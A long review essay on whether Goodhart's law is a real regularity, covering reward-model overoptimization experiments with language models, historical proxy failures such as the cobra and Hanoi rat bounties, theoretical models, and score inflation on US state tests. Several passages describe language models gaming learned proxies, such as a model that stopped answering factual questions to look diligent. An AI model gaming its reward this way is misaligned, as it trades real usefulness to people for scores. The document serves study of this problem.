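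Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and treated the average score of two gold models as the goal. The proxy score kept rising, but by the end of training 41 to 66 percent of its rise was not matched by a rise in the gold score. In one run this share grew from 7 percent early on to 39 percent, whereas a regressional effect with normal errors would have kept it constant. The gold score mostly stopped improving rather than falling. It never ended more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak, so the models were on rung 3 and hardly on rung 4. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the drop was somewhat larger in a run with a weaker penalty.

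The level average hid some serious damage. One proxy favoured answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. Before training against this proxy, a Llama model answered 35 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. Afterwards, it answered 2 percent correctly and left 98 percent unanswered, even though its average gold score had risen.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran experiments on creative writing, and in some of them performance on the goal clearly fell. Their proxies were language models that read two stories and picked the better one. The gold judge was a larger model trained on Reddit votes, and they converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as in chess. In one run the rating reached 803 and then dropped to 501, which means the gold judge would prefer the story from the peak to the one from the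 end about 85 percent of the time.

On average, ratings fell by 60 points from peak to end when the proxy gave only a verdict, and by 130 when it reasoned first. Part of this drop must be the optimizer's curse, because each run's peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings. Wang and colleagues mostly avoided this by smoothing their curves before looking for a peak. More pressure did not always make the stories worse. Of the five penalty strengths that Raychev and colleagues compared, the weakest gave the highest gold rating.

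Other researchers have tried to prevent the decline by lowering the scores of answers that the proxy may have misjudged. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several proxies and used either their lowest score or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This stopped the gold score from falling with best-of-n, but reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. A plain average of the proxies was less reliable, and still led to overoptimization when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the hump with a different family of models and reduced it with an ensemble that needs less compute because its three scoring heads share one network.

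An ensemble can detect an error only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent because every member made similar mistakes. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately, but that did not solve the problem. An ensemble can also do worse than a single proxy. When Wang and colleagues used the lower of two scores from proxies of different families, other language models preferred the results to the untrained model's answers 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a single proxy.

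*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) models which answers resemble the proxy's training data and steers the optimizer away from the rest. With proxies of three different sizes, both proxy and gold scores kept rising throughout training.

A developer can also collect new comparisons as the model changes and retrain the proxy on them. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that if k rounds, each with a new proxy, cover the same total distance d, the final gold score should rise by βd log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Overoptimization tended to shrink over the rounds, with most of the improvement in the first three, and a little remained after the fourth. These diminishing gains roughly agree with the formula,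 because a logarithm also grows more and more slowly. But the proxies became more accurate over the rounds, so α and β probably did not stay the same.

Performance on the goal therefore often falls when a developer optimizes hard for a single fixed proxy, but an imperfect proxy does not make this inevitable. Limiting the optimization, using pessimistic reward estimates or collecting fresh data can make performance level off instead, or delay the fall beyond the range anyone has tested.

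### How much optimization a dataset can support

A developer with a given number of comparisons would like to know how hard to optimize. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that the achievable gain in the gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data, not the proxy.

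They derive this from a simple model. Every possible answer has a gold score, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given question with probability p. The developer knows nothing about the scores except the results of M comparisons between pairs of answers. Two limits then apply:

1. **Divergence.** Raising the average of a normal quantity by x standard deviations requires at least x²/2 nats. With K nats, the gain is therefore at most σ√(2K).
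2. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The developer has no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the comparisons reveal the highest-scoring answer among the 2pM. The highest of N normal scores is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful calculation gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

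The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get within a factor of about √2 of it when K and the effective amount of data are large. The developer chooses about √(2M) answers, compares every pair to get their full ranking, and picks the best relevant answer in that ranking. The same scaling holds if the labels are noisy.

Suppose that a fraction p = 0.01 of answers is relevant. With M = 600 comparisons, the gain cannot exceed 2.3 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it cannot exceed 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence of about log(pM), which is roughly 2 nats for the small dataset and 8 for the large one. A lower divergence wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks overoptimization.

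To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They created datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons by having the gold model judge pairs of answers to up to 1,000 questions. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 new questions, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They fitted a + b√(log M) to these peaks. The fit explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation (R²) with accurate labels and 95 to 96 percent with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the accurate ones. Results were almost the same when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning.

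The fits are impressive, but they support only part of the theory. For the smallest proxy with accurate labels, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 percent. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a straight line in log M over this range of M, though tests with the larger proxies did favour the square root. The evidence against much faster growth, in proportion to M or √M, is far stronger.

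The explanation is also less well supported than the formula. Since the test questions were new, the proxies had not been trained on any comparison involving the answers. If each answer's score were independent of the others, as in the model, the proxies would have carried no information about these answers and gained nothing. They succeeded because they generalized from one question to another, which the model represents only through the chance that the same answer is relevant to both.

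Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peaks, which is the main limitation of their work for the question of harm. Their formula gives the best result a developer can achieve, which levels off once K exceeds log M. It does not estimate how much a developer loses by optimizing past the peak. The regularity therefore covers only rung 3, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves also cover rung 4.

### Predictions and constants

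Within one experimental setup, the regularity works as a useful empirical law. The best-of-n curve predicted results under much stronger optimization, and the size of a proxy predicted how high the gold score peaked. An engineer who can see the gold score can therefore measure the effects of weak optimization and estimate those of stronger optimization, as long as the proxy and the optimization method stay the same.

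The general shape does not always carry over from one setup to another, and nothing more specific does. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of three sizes with a method that rewards varied output instead of penalizing divergence. At similar divergences, the model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimized, but those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion were not. Overoptimization showed no consistent trend with model size that could have predicted this.

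The method of optimization can matter as much as the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example small enough to calculate exactly. With one proxy, a flexible optimizer raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40, while a more restricted optimizer ended at 0.60. With another proxy, whose errors were in a different place, the restricted optimizer lowered the true reward to 0.04.

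Even with the right formula, small errors in the constants can move the predicted peak far from its true position. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on α/β. It is at 7.4 nats when that ratio is 2, but moves to 11.5 nats if β is 10 percent smaller. A developer who borrowed the constants from a similar project could easily stop optimizing far too early or too late.

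These measurements could be replaced if a simpler test predicted how well a proxy holds up under optimization. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for one: proxies that predicted held-out comparisons equally well seemed to hold up equally well under optimization. Later results are discouraging. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the accuracy of the implicit reward and the quality of the model among models of the same size. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned before they answered were more accurate on existing stories but led to lower peaks in seven of eight comparisons. A judge that was 79.2 percent accurate trained a better writer than a later version of itself that was 82.3 percent accurate.

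As far as the experimenters could tell, none of the models in these measurements were trying to deceive anyone. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### From a gold model to human approval

A reward model trained on people's choices is a simpler system learning to imitate a more complex one from limited data. Gold-model experiments reproduce this part of the problem, so they are good evidence that the same kind of overoptimization can happen with people. OpenAI had already seen the true objective fall in its work on summaries.

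The numbers are less certain, because a gold model and its proxies are usually neural networks of similar design and may share mistakes that people would not make. An answer that benefits from a shared mistake gets a high score from both, so the experiment counts it as an improvement. In the riddle about something full of holes, the gold model gave 0.48 to "A sponge" and 0.55 to the answer that best-of-30,000 selected, which was about a pothole.

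In one of Raychev and colleagues' experiments, 94 percent of the stories from the peak of training began with the same line. The gold judge, which compared stories in pairs, rated them highly, but someone who read twenty of them would probably be less impressed. A different language model compared the best stories from the two kinds of proxy and preferred those from the kind the gold judge favoured in only 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

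Using real people as judges would add another source of error, because people can prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. This kind of failure can't occur with a gold model, because whatever it scores highly is good by definition. The curves therefore measure the gap between a reward model and the judgements it was trained on, but not the gap between those judgements and what people want. If optimization widens both gaps, the results could start getting worse for people while the gold score is still rising.

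## The case that it is folk wisdom

Gao and colleagues chose the goal, the proxy and the measure of pressure before looking at their results. People who invoke Goodhart's law about hospitals, schools or future AI rarely do this. A sceptic can therefore accept the theorems and the fitted curves and still say that the law people quote is an adage they apply afterwards to whatever went wrong.

### A law that fits any outcome

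In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast method for solving linear optimization problems. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* retells how he used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

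This story seems to confirm Goodhart's law, because the diet that scored best on the proxy was absurd, but it also seems to count against the law, because Dantzig saw the problem immediately and came to no harm. The popular wording, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure", fits both readings.

Defenders of the law can just as easily explain cases where a proxy works. A commenter on *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a 2021 post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, writes that nobody has found a counterexample outside the law's "built in exceptions". One exception is for proxies that are close enough to the goal, such as the baseball statistics in *Moneyball*. Another is for cases where people gain too little from a high score to chase it. Both exceptions are sensible, but unless defenders set their limits in advance, they can explain away any counterexample.

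The writer Dan Davies tries to narrow the law instead. In *goodhart as epistemologist* he points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature, which remains a good measure. On his reading, the law applies only to intermediate measures, which people target because they believe they are related to what they care about. In *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* he adds that it is "not really a law", more an alert that a manager is controlling the wrong thing. He gives the number of smallpox cases as an example of a direct measure. But a reader replied that health officials see only reported cases, and could reduce those by testing less. If officials had done that, a defender of the narrow version could have said that reported cases were an intermediate measure all along.

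Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly one views the system. The rat bounty in Hanoi, for example, failed for the officials who offered it but worked well for the people who bred rats to collect it.

The adage can still be true and useful. Someone who remembers it before setting a target will ask how people could hit the target without doing what she wants, which is worth asking even if the answer is often reassuring. Chin, in *Goodhart's Law isn't as useful as you might think*, complains only that the adage describes a problem without saying what to do about it. He prefers a version that lists what people do under pressure to meet a target, such as improving the system or distorting it, because a manager can then try to make improvement the easier choice. This is good advice, but it doesn't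 tell the manager how likely distortion is.

### What a test has to fix in advance

A dispute about air conditioners shows how hard it is to test even a small example. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth began *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* with a portable air conditioner rated 4.7 out of 5 stars on Amazon. Its single hose blew hot air from the room out of the window, so warm air had to leak in from outside to replace it. A second hose would have avoided this. Buyers could feel the cold air at the front of the machine but could not easily notice the leak, so on Wentworth's account they gave high ratings to a bad design.

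Others disagreed, pointing out that a well-known review site recommended a one-hose air conditioner to people on a budget. One reply was that the theory already predicted favourable reports. That is true, but it means that no number of them could have settled the matter. The official efficiency ratings were not decisive either. They suggested that a second hose made a difference of 20 to 30 percent, but Wentworth found that they gave 80 percent of their weight to conditions in which it was only 3°F warmer outdoors than indoors.

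So Wentworth ran an experiment comparing an air conditioner with one hose and with two, and set out his test and predictions in *Preregistration* (2022) before he took any measurements. His main metric was how much cooler the room became than the outdoors. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the second hose helped much less than either he or his opponent, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, had predicted. Wentworth concluded that the metric had mostly failed to measure what he meant it to. When he compared the room with a control test instead, the second hose roughly doubled the cooling, from 2.6°F to 5.1°F. He warned readers to be suspicious of any analysis he had not registered in advance.

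The experiment did not settle the dispute. But without the preregistration, Wentworth could have reported the second comparison alone, and the example would have looked like a clear confirmation.

A claim about institutions would need more preparation. Suppose a city plans to pay schools according to their exam results. A testable prediction is that, after three years, pupils at these schools will do worse on a second exam that doesn't affect the payments than pupils at similar schools without payments. Unlike "the exam will cease to be a good measure", this prediction specifies a stand-in for the goal, the amount of pressure, a comparison and a date, and it commits the forecaster to rung 5 of the ladder. Testing a general law would also require a rule for choosing which targets to study, applied before anyone knew how they turned out.

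### Cobras, rats and nails

The best-known examples of Goodhart's law did not enter the literature through any such rule. In the most famous one, British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it, then released them when it ended. The Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue organisation, traced the story through newspapers and government files in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*.

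In 1872 the Madras government did offer a bounty of two annas for each venomous snake. People handed in 74 snakes that March and 425,057 in March 1873. The year's rewards came to £15,728, and in May the government halved the bounty and limited it to cobras. That September a newspaper report mentioned an allegation that people were breeding cobras, but doubted it because the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no cases. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding. The society's secretary called it "highly improbable" and knew of no cobra that had bred in confinement. He thought the rumour probably came from people who found snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001.

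The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation or a prosecution. This doesn't prove that nobody bred cobras, but the only evidence that anyone did is a rumour that its first known reporter doubted. John and colleagues still include the cobra effect in their table of proxy failures, citing Siebert.

The Hanoi rat story is much better documented. In Gilbert's *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018), the historian Michael Vann describes finding a file in the French colonial archives with more than 100 sheets of daily totals from 1902. The count began at about 500 dead rats a day and at one point exceeded 20,000. Over about six years, Vann found other sources that explained the figures. These sources confirm the tailless rats and the rat farms, and describe a black market that brought rats to Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

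This is good evidence that people gamed the bounty, but weaker evidence that the result reached rung 5, because the daily sheets record only dead rats. Nobody knows how many living rats there would have been without the bounty.

In the usual version of the Soviet nail story, a factory with a quota for the number of nails made only tiny ones, and when planners switched to a quota by weight, it made only huge ones. Newsweek reported in 1957 that this had happened at a factory in Kuibyshev, but the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil seems to have printed a cartoon in 1954 of a factory that met its quota with a single gigantic nail. The report may be a retelling of the joke, or both may be based on something that happened.

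The general problem was real, whether or not the story about the nails is true. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, complained in 1959 that chandeliers were too heavy because the plan for them was in tons. Factories made sheet steel too thick for the same reason. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, finds that false accounting by managers was apparently widespread in some industries and periods, and commonly involved a conspiracy. These cases show that the targets caused waste, but not that the factories would have produced more of value without them.

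Better documentation would not solve the problem of selection. The table by John and colleagues lists only proxy failures, about two dozen of them, from the Vietnam War to the mating displays of animals. Suppose that organisations set 10,000 targets. There would be 100 stories of failure if 1 percent of the targets failed spectacularly and people retold every such failure, but also if every target failed and people retold 1 percent of the failures. The table is therefore useful for learning how proxies fail, but it provides almost no basis for estimating how often they do.

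### Institutions as overfitted models

Without a count, some people generalize by analogy. In a 2022 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which holds that if people optimize a measure effectively, what it was meant to measure "will grow worse". His analogy is to overfitting. A developer trains a model on a fixed set of examples but wants it to do well on new ones. At first the model improves on both. With further training, it keeps improving on the training examples but often gets worse on new ones.

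Sohl-Dickstein extends the pattern to schools that teach to the test, scientists who receive a bonus for each paper, politicians, social media and capitalism. Sohl-Dickstein calls these examples "possibly facile" and asks researchers to connect overfitting and the social sciences mathematically. In places, the essay includes the claim that the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimized anything. This is rung 5, which is stronger than the rung 4 that the definition requires.

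The strong version is unreliable even in machine learning. In the essay's demonstration, three models learn from the same 10 data points. The model with 4 parameters cannot fit them exactly but gives a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters fits every point but behaves wildly everywhere else. The model with 10,000 parameters also fits every point and is smooth in between. The largest model therefore optimizes the proxy as well as possible and still does well on the goal. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that making models larger works surprisingly well, but advises against treating institutions this way.

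The analogy with overfitting also has a more basic weakness. Training examples are usually a random sample of the cases the developer cares about, so their errors are due to chance and shrink as the sample grows. A school exam is not a random sample of a good education, and a longer exam with the same kinds of questions would leave out the same things. A developer can also set some data aside, test the model on it during training and stop when the results get worse, but an education ministry has no comparable store of true results. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Constructing Goodhart* (2019) makes the similar point that overfitting fits the general pattern, but most of its remedies do not carry over to problems in management.

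### No effect in a random network

In his post, Wentworth tries to build a simple system in which optimizing a reasonable proxy does more harm than not optimizing at all, and finds this surprisingly difficult. The theorems about independent errors showed that adding random noise to the goal is not enough, so he turns to a causal network, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop.

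His example is the nail factory. The inputs, such as the number of machines and the shape of the mould, affect the number of nails, their size and their strength, which together determine the economic value of the output. The number of nails is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to buy, because in this network machines affect value only through that number. But it works badly for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould makes more nails but smaller ones. A proxy is safe if every path from the inputs to the goal passes through it. Otherwise, optimizing it can damage whatever lies on the other paths.

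But Wentworth argues that if someone draws the network's parameters at random, the damage probably will not occur, at least not at first. A random mould is as likely to be too big as too small. If the factory has been making giant, useless nails, a smaller mould lets it make more nails, closer to a useful size.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that the value of the nails is the sum of their number, size and strength, and that each of ten settings affects all three by random amounts drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. If a manager uses number as the proxy and changes the settings in whatever direction raises it fastest, total value falls in only about 2.5 percent of cases. If the proxy omits ten features instead of two, total value falls in 17 percent of cases. The figure stays below 50 percent however many features the proxy omits, because the side effects are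 as likely to help as to harm, while the effect on the proxy is always positive.

Harm therefore needs a special explanation, and Wentworth's is that real systems do not start at random points. If a change obviously improves one feature without damaging another, people in the factory will usually agree to it quickly. Once they have made all such changes, they are at a Pareto optimum, where improving any feature makes another worse. From there, pushing for more nails must reduce their size or strength. This may not lower the total value at first, since a perfectionist factory may be making too few nails. But if the manager keeps pushing, the factory will eventually pass the best compromise.

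This explanation implies that targets should do the most harm in organisations that were already well run, and could do a lot of good in badly run ones. This prediction is more specific than the adage, and it could turn out to be false. The explanation also assumes that the possibilities stay fixed, but a manager under pressure to make more nails might invent a process that makes more and better ones.

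One reply to Wentworth's starting point is that people choose proxies they can measure easily and soon, rather than drawing them at random. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a score for scientists based on citations, and argues that it was chosen largely because the data were available. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* notes that journals would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but cannot find out in time. The features that proxies omit therefore tend to be slow or difficult to observe, and people can neglect them unnoticed. John and colleagues add that actions that raise only the proxy often seem to take less effort than actions that also serve the goal. They suggest that in more complex systems, the best action for the proxy is less likely to be the best one for the goal,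 but say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

This makes harmful side effects more likely than in a random network, but it fits awkwardly with the Pareto explanation. If nobody can easily observe the strength of the nails, nobody will have made every improvement to it that was possible without making fewer nails. The factory will then have slack, so a push for more nails could leave their strength unchanged or even improve it.

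### The reverse Goodhart problem

In his post, Armstrong asks why the goal should do worse than the proxy rather than better. He separates two claims. The first is that maximizing the proxy raises the goal by less than maximizing the goal itself would, which is almost a tautology. The second is that under strong optimization the goal rises more slowly and eventually falls. This is not a tautology, because for every goal G that behaves this way, there is a mirror-image goal, 2M - G, that does the opposite, where M is the proxy. Since M = G + error, the mirror-image goal equals M + error, so it differs from G only in the sign of the error.

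In the earlier example of answer length, the proxy gave one point per word, and an answer of L words had quality L - L²/1000. The mirror-image quality is L + L²/1000.

| Words | Proxy | Quality | Mirror-image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |

For answers of up to 100 words, the proxy is equally accurate for both goals. Beyond 500 words, quality falls, while the mirror-image quality rises more than twice as fast as the proxy. Someone who thought the two goals equally likely would expect an average quality of exactly L, so she should make the answers as long as possible. To expect harm, she needs a reason to think one column more likely than the other. She has one here, because readers run out of patience, but that is a fact about readers rather than about proxies in general.

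One commenter accuses Armstrong of begging the question by assuming a convenient goal into existence. Another compares him to a marksman who draws the bullseye after firing. The mirror-image goal does well because its definition contains the proxy. Someone who had wanted that goal from the start would have chosen a different proxy and missed the goal in some other way. This criticism of the construction is fair, but it shows only that proxies usually miss, and a near miss is still much better than a random shot. The second commenter thinks disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension of the goal.

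Armstrong also gives more natural examples, such as a person who cares about average welfare and uses the welfare of the worst-off as the proxy. Some of his other cases are less convincing. If the proxy is the logarithm of the goal, the goal grows faster than the proxy, but both rank all the options identically, so under certainty the proxy is perfect. A commenter offers a better case, in which the goal is x² + y, the proxy is x, and x and y compete for the same effort. With half a unit of effort, putting everything into x yields 0.25 and putting everything into y yields 0.5. With 10 units, the results are 100 and 10. The proxy is therefore bad under light optimization and excellent under heavy optimization. Similarly, an expert strategy in a game may lose to a beginner's strategy until the player has practised it enough.

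Armstrong concludes that people who expect Goodhart problems must know something special about human values. One possibility is that values are fragile, meaning that losing one important thing spoils the rest. Suppose two features share 10 units of resources and start with 5 each. Moving all 10 units to the first feature lowers the goal from 5 to 0 if the goal equals the smaller amount, but raises it from 5 to 10 if the goal equals the larger. Food and water resemble the first case, since plenty of one does not make up for a lack of the other. A company that needs only one of its research projects to succeed is closer to the second.

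Another commenter argues from experience that Goodhart saw many measures diverge from their goals for the worse and none for the better, and that such a one-sided record could hardly be chance. But selection could also produce that record. When a target does more good than expected, nobody has a problem to explain, so the case is unlikely to become a cautionary tale.

The most careful reply tries to repair the law by treating it as a default. We should expect a powerful optimizer to cause an extremal effect, in which the goal falls back to its average, unless we have good reason to think the link between proxy and goal will hold in unfamiliar conditions. The number of protons and neutrons in an object is a safe proxy for its mass because physics guarantees the link over an enormous range, but nothing similar guarantees the link between national income and human flourishing.

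This version could be tested if someone judged whether there was a good reason before seeing the result. Its prediction depends on what "average" means. If the goal falls back to its level before anyone optimized, people lose only their gains. If it falls to the average over all the conditions a powerful optimizer could create, they may lose far more, since most of those conditions might not suit people at all. As in Wentworth's factory, the size of the loss depends on how much better the starting point was than the alternatives, and nobody can learn that from the proxy.

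## How often pursuing a proxy makes matters worse

If Goodhart's law is a regularity, researchers should be able to count how often it holds in cases that nobody picked for their outcome. Two kinds of research come close to this. Some researchers have simulated thousands of decision problems with randomly drawn goals and proxies. Others have evaluated real targets, mostly in schools, by checking the results against a second measure that nobody had a reason to manipulate.

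### A fall in one result out of five

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues ran the simulations in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each problem has a limited number of states (situations), a few actions available in each, and a reward for each state the agent reaches. In some problems the agent crosses a grid of up to 14 by 14 squares. In others it walks beside a cliff and has a 50 percent risk of falling at every step next to the edge. The rest have a branching structure or random connections between as many as 512 states.

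For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and made the first one the goal. They then mixed the two in different proportions to produce ten proxies, ranging from close copies of the goal to functions barely related to it. They measured how well the agent did on the goal at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from none, where the agent chose its actions at random, to the maximum, where it followed the best policy for the proxy. They applied the pressure using two methods, and the choice of method made almost no difference to the results.

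The researchers counted a failure whenever performance on the goal ended below its earlier peak. This happened in 19.3 percent of 30,400 results, and they describe the effect as common but not universal.

A failure in this sense counts as rung 4 of the ladder, however small the drop. Most drops were small. In Karwowski and colleagues' follow-up experiments, the average drop was less than 3 percent of the distance between the worst and the best policy, counting cases without a drop as zero. Their measure compares the end of optimization with the peak rather than the start, so it doesn't distinguish agents that did worse than random behaviour (rung 5) from agents that only lost part of what they had gained.

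### Why an imperfect proxy often does no damage

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every imperfect proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Yet in four fifths of the simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, optimizing the proxy never made performance on the true goal fall from its peak. Their explanation uses the same geometry as that proof, in which each policy is a point in space.

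Together these points fill a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. The corners are policies that never randomize. The goal and the proxy each correspond to a direction in this space, and the angle between them measures how much they differ. Some corner always scores highest on the proxy. When the angle is small, that corner is often also the best for the goal, so fully optimizing the proxy can give the best result for the goal even though the proxy scores many other policies wrongly.

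If the proxy and the goal are highest at different corners of the space, pursuing the proxy can lower the goal along the way. Suppose the space is a flat map with a wall along its eastern edge. The proxy rises fastest in a direction 10 degrees north of east and the goal in a direction 20 degrees south of east, so the angle between them is 30 degrees. An agent that follows the proxy's direction raises the proxy by 1 and the goal by 0.87 for each unit of distance. When the agent reaches the wall, it can still raise the proxy by moving north along the wall, but each unit of distance now raises the proxy by only 0.17 and lowers the goal by 0.34.

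A closer proxy would have avoided this. If the goal had pointed 5 degrees north of east, sliding north would have raised it too. In general, the goal can start to fall at a wall only if the angle between goal and proxy exceeds the angle between the proxy and the wall's perpendicular, which is 10 degrees here. A real decision problem has many walls, which the agent hits one after another. The angle between the proxy and the perpendicular shrinks along the way, so the risk of a fall grows as optimization continues.

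The change from success to failure can be abrupt. In the smallest example, with two states and two actions, the policy that scores best on the proxy changes once the angle between goal and proxy passes a threshold. A slightly worse proxy can therefore lead the agent to a completely different policy.

The follow-up experiments loosely support this account. Wider angles went with larger drops and earlier peaks, but the angle explained only about 8 percent of the variation in the size of the drop. The number of states made no detectable difference. Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the problem will persist in larger and more realistic settings, though even their larger problems were tiny compared with those modern AI systems deal with.

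### A stopping rule and its price

At each wall, the proxy begins to rise more slowly per unit of distance, which a developer can observe without knowing the goal. Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this slowdown. If the developer knows that the angle between goal and proxy is at most θ, she should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible gain. In the example, θ is 30 degrees and the threshold is 0.5. The gain falls from 1 to 0.17 at the wall, so she stops there, just before the goal would have started to fall.

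They prove that no goal within the angle θ can fall before this point. The proof also covers goals that would have continued to rise, and following the rule loses further gains on those goals. A goal that points 40 degrees north of east is also 30 degrees from the proxy, and sliding north would have raised it by 0.64 per unit. The developer cannot tell the two goals apart, so she gives up this gain.

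In the simulations, the early-stopping rule prevented every drop, but on average it achieved less true reward than full optimization of the proxy. The loss ranged from an average of 10 percent in the random problems to 44 percent in the cliff problem. Even where full optimization caused a drop, a line fitted to the results suggests that stopping early gave more true reward only when the drop exceeded about a fifth of the goal's range. The rule makes sense mainly for someone who must avoid any drop and can put a reliable limit on the angle, since the guarantee disappears if the true angle is wider than that limit.

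### Why 19.3 percent is not the rate for real proxies

The 19.3 percent figure depends on the mixture of problems and proxies in the experiment, and a larger share of distant proxies would have raised it. Nobody knows which mixture would represent the proxies that governments, companies and AI developers use.

The errors in the simulated proxies also come from an unrelated random function, whereas real proxies tend to omit whatever is slow or hard to observe. And the simulations include nobody who tries to manipulate the proxy, like the rat breeders of Hanoi. Both differences suggest that the real rate is higher. But people can test a proxy before they rely on it, and they often notice damage and stop, whereas the simulations pushed almost every proxy close to its limit.

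The result counts against the strongest wording of the law. With proxies of mixed quality and random errors, strong optimization usually did not reduce the goal's value from its peak.

### State tests against a second test

The best evidence from real institutions comes from schools. Since the 1990s, many American states have rewarded or punished schools according to their pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and has no direct consequences for them or their teachers. If pupils have learned more mathematics, both scores should rise, but if their teachers have only drilled the kinds of question on the state test, NAEP scores should stay much the same.

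*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) is the most thorough early comparison. The table adds later comparisons from a review, *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025). Gains are in standard deviations of pupils' scores. A gain of 0.1 would move an average pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

| Comparison | Gain on state test | Gain on NAEP |
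|---|---|---|
| Texas, grade 4 reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| New York, grade 8 mathematics, 2005–09 | Over 0.5 | Under 0.1 |
| 26 states, 2003–05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Four states, mathematics, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Four states, reading, per year, 1992–2003 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

If NAEP is the better guide, the state tests exaggerated progress, often by a factor of three or four. Ho and Polikoff warn that a gap between the two tests doesn't prove score inflation. Pupils may have started trying harder on the state test, or teachers may have moved their lessons closer to state standards that NAEP covers less fully.

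Evidence from Kentucky favours the view that score gains there were inflated. The state reported gains in every subject in 1997 (White 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*). But when Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked teachers about the first gains in their schools, the teachers gave much more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Klein and colleagues cite Koretz and Barron's later study of the gains themselves, RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, among those that found inflated scores. However, *Source of Lake Wobegon* calls the evidence that high stakes cause inflation "less than abundant", and objects that one of the main studies identified neither the school district nor the tests.

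In Texas, the state test may also have stopped distinguishing good schools from bad ones. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils at 20 schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools that did well on one of these tests usually did well on the others, with correlations between school averages of 0.71 to 0.88. The correlations with the state test were between -0.07 and 0.21, so a school's average on the state test barely predicted its average on the others. This looks like rung 2, but among individual pupils the state test still had correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 with the other tests. Klein and colleagues also caution that 20 schools from one part of Texas may not be typical.

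Some of the progress was real. Grade 4 mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43 in Texas between 1992 and 1996, well above the national increase. In grade 4 reading and grade 8 mathematics, Texas improved at about the same rate as the rest of the country.

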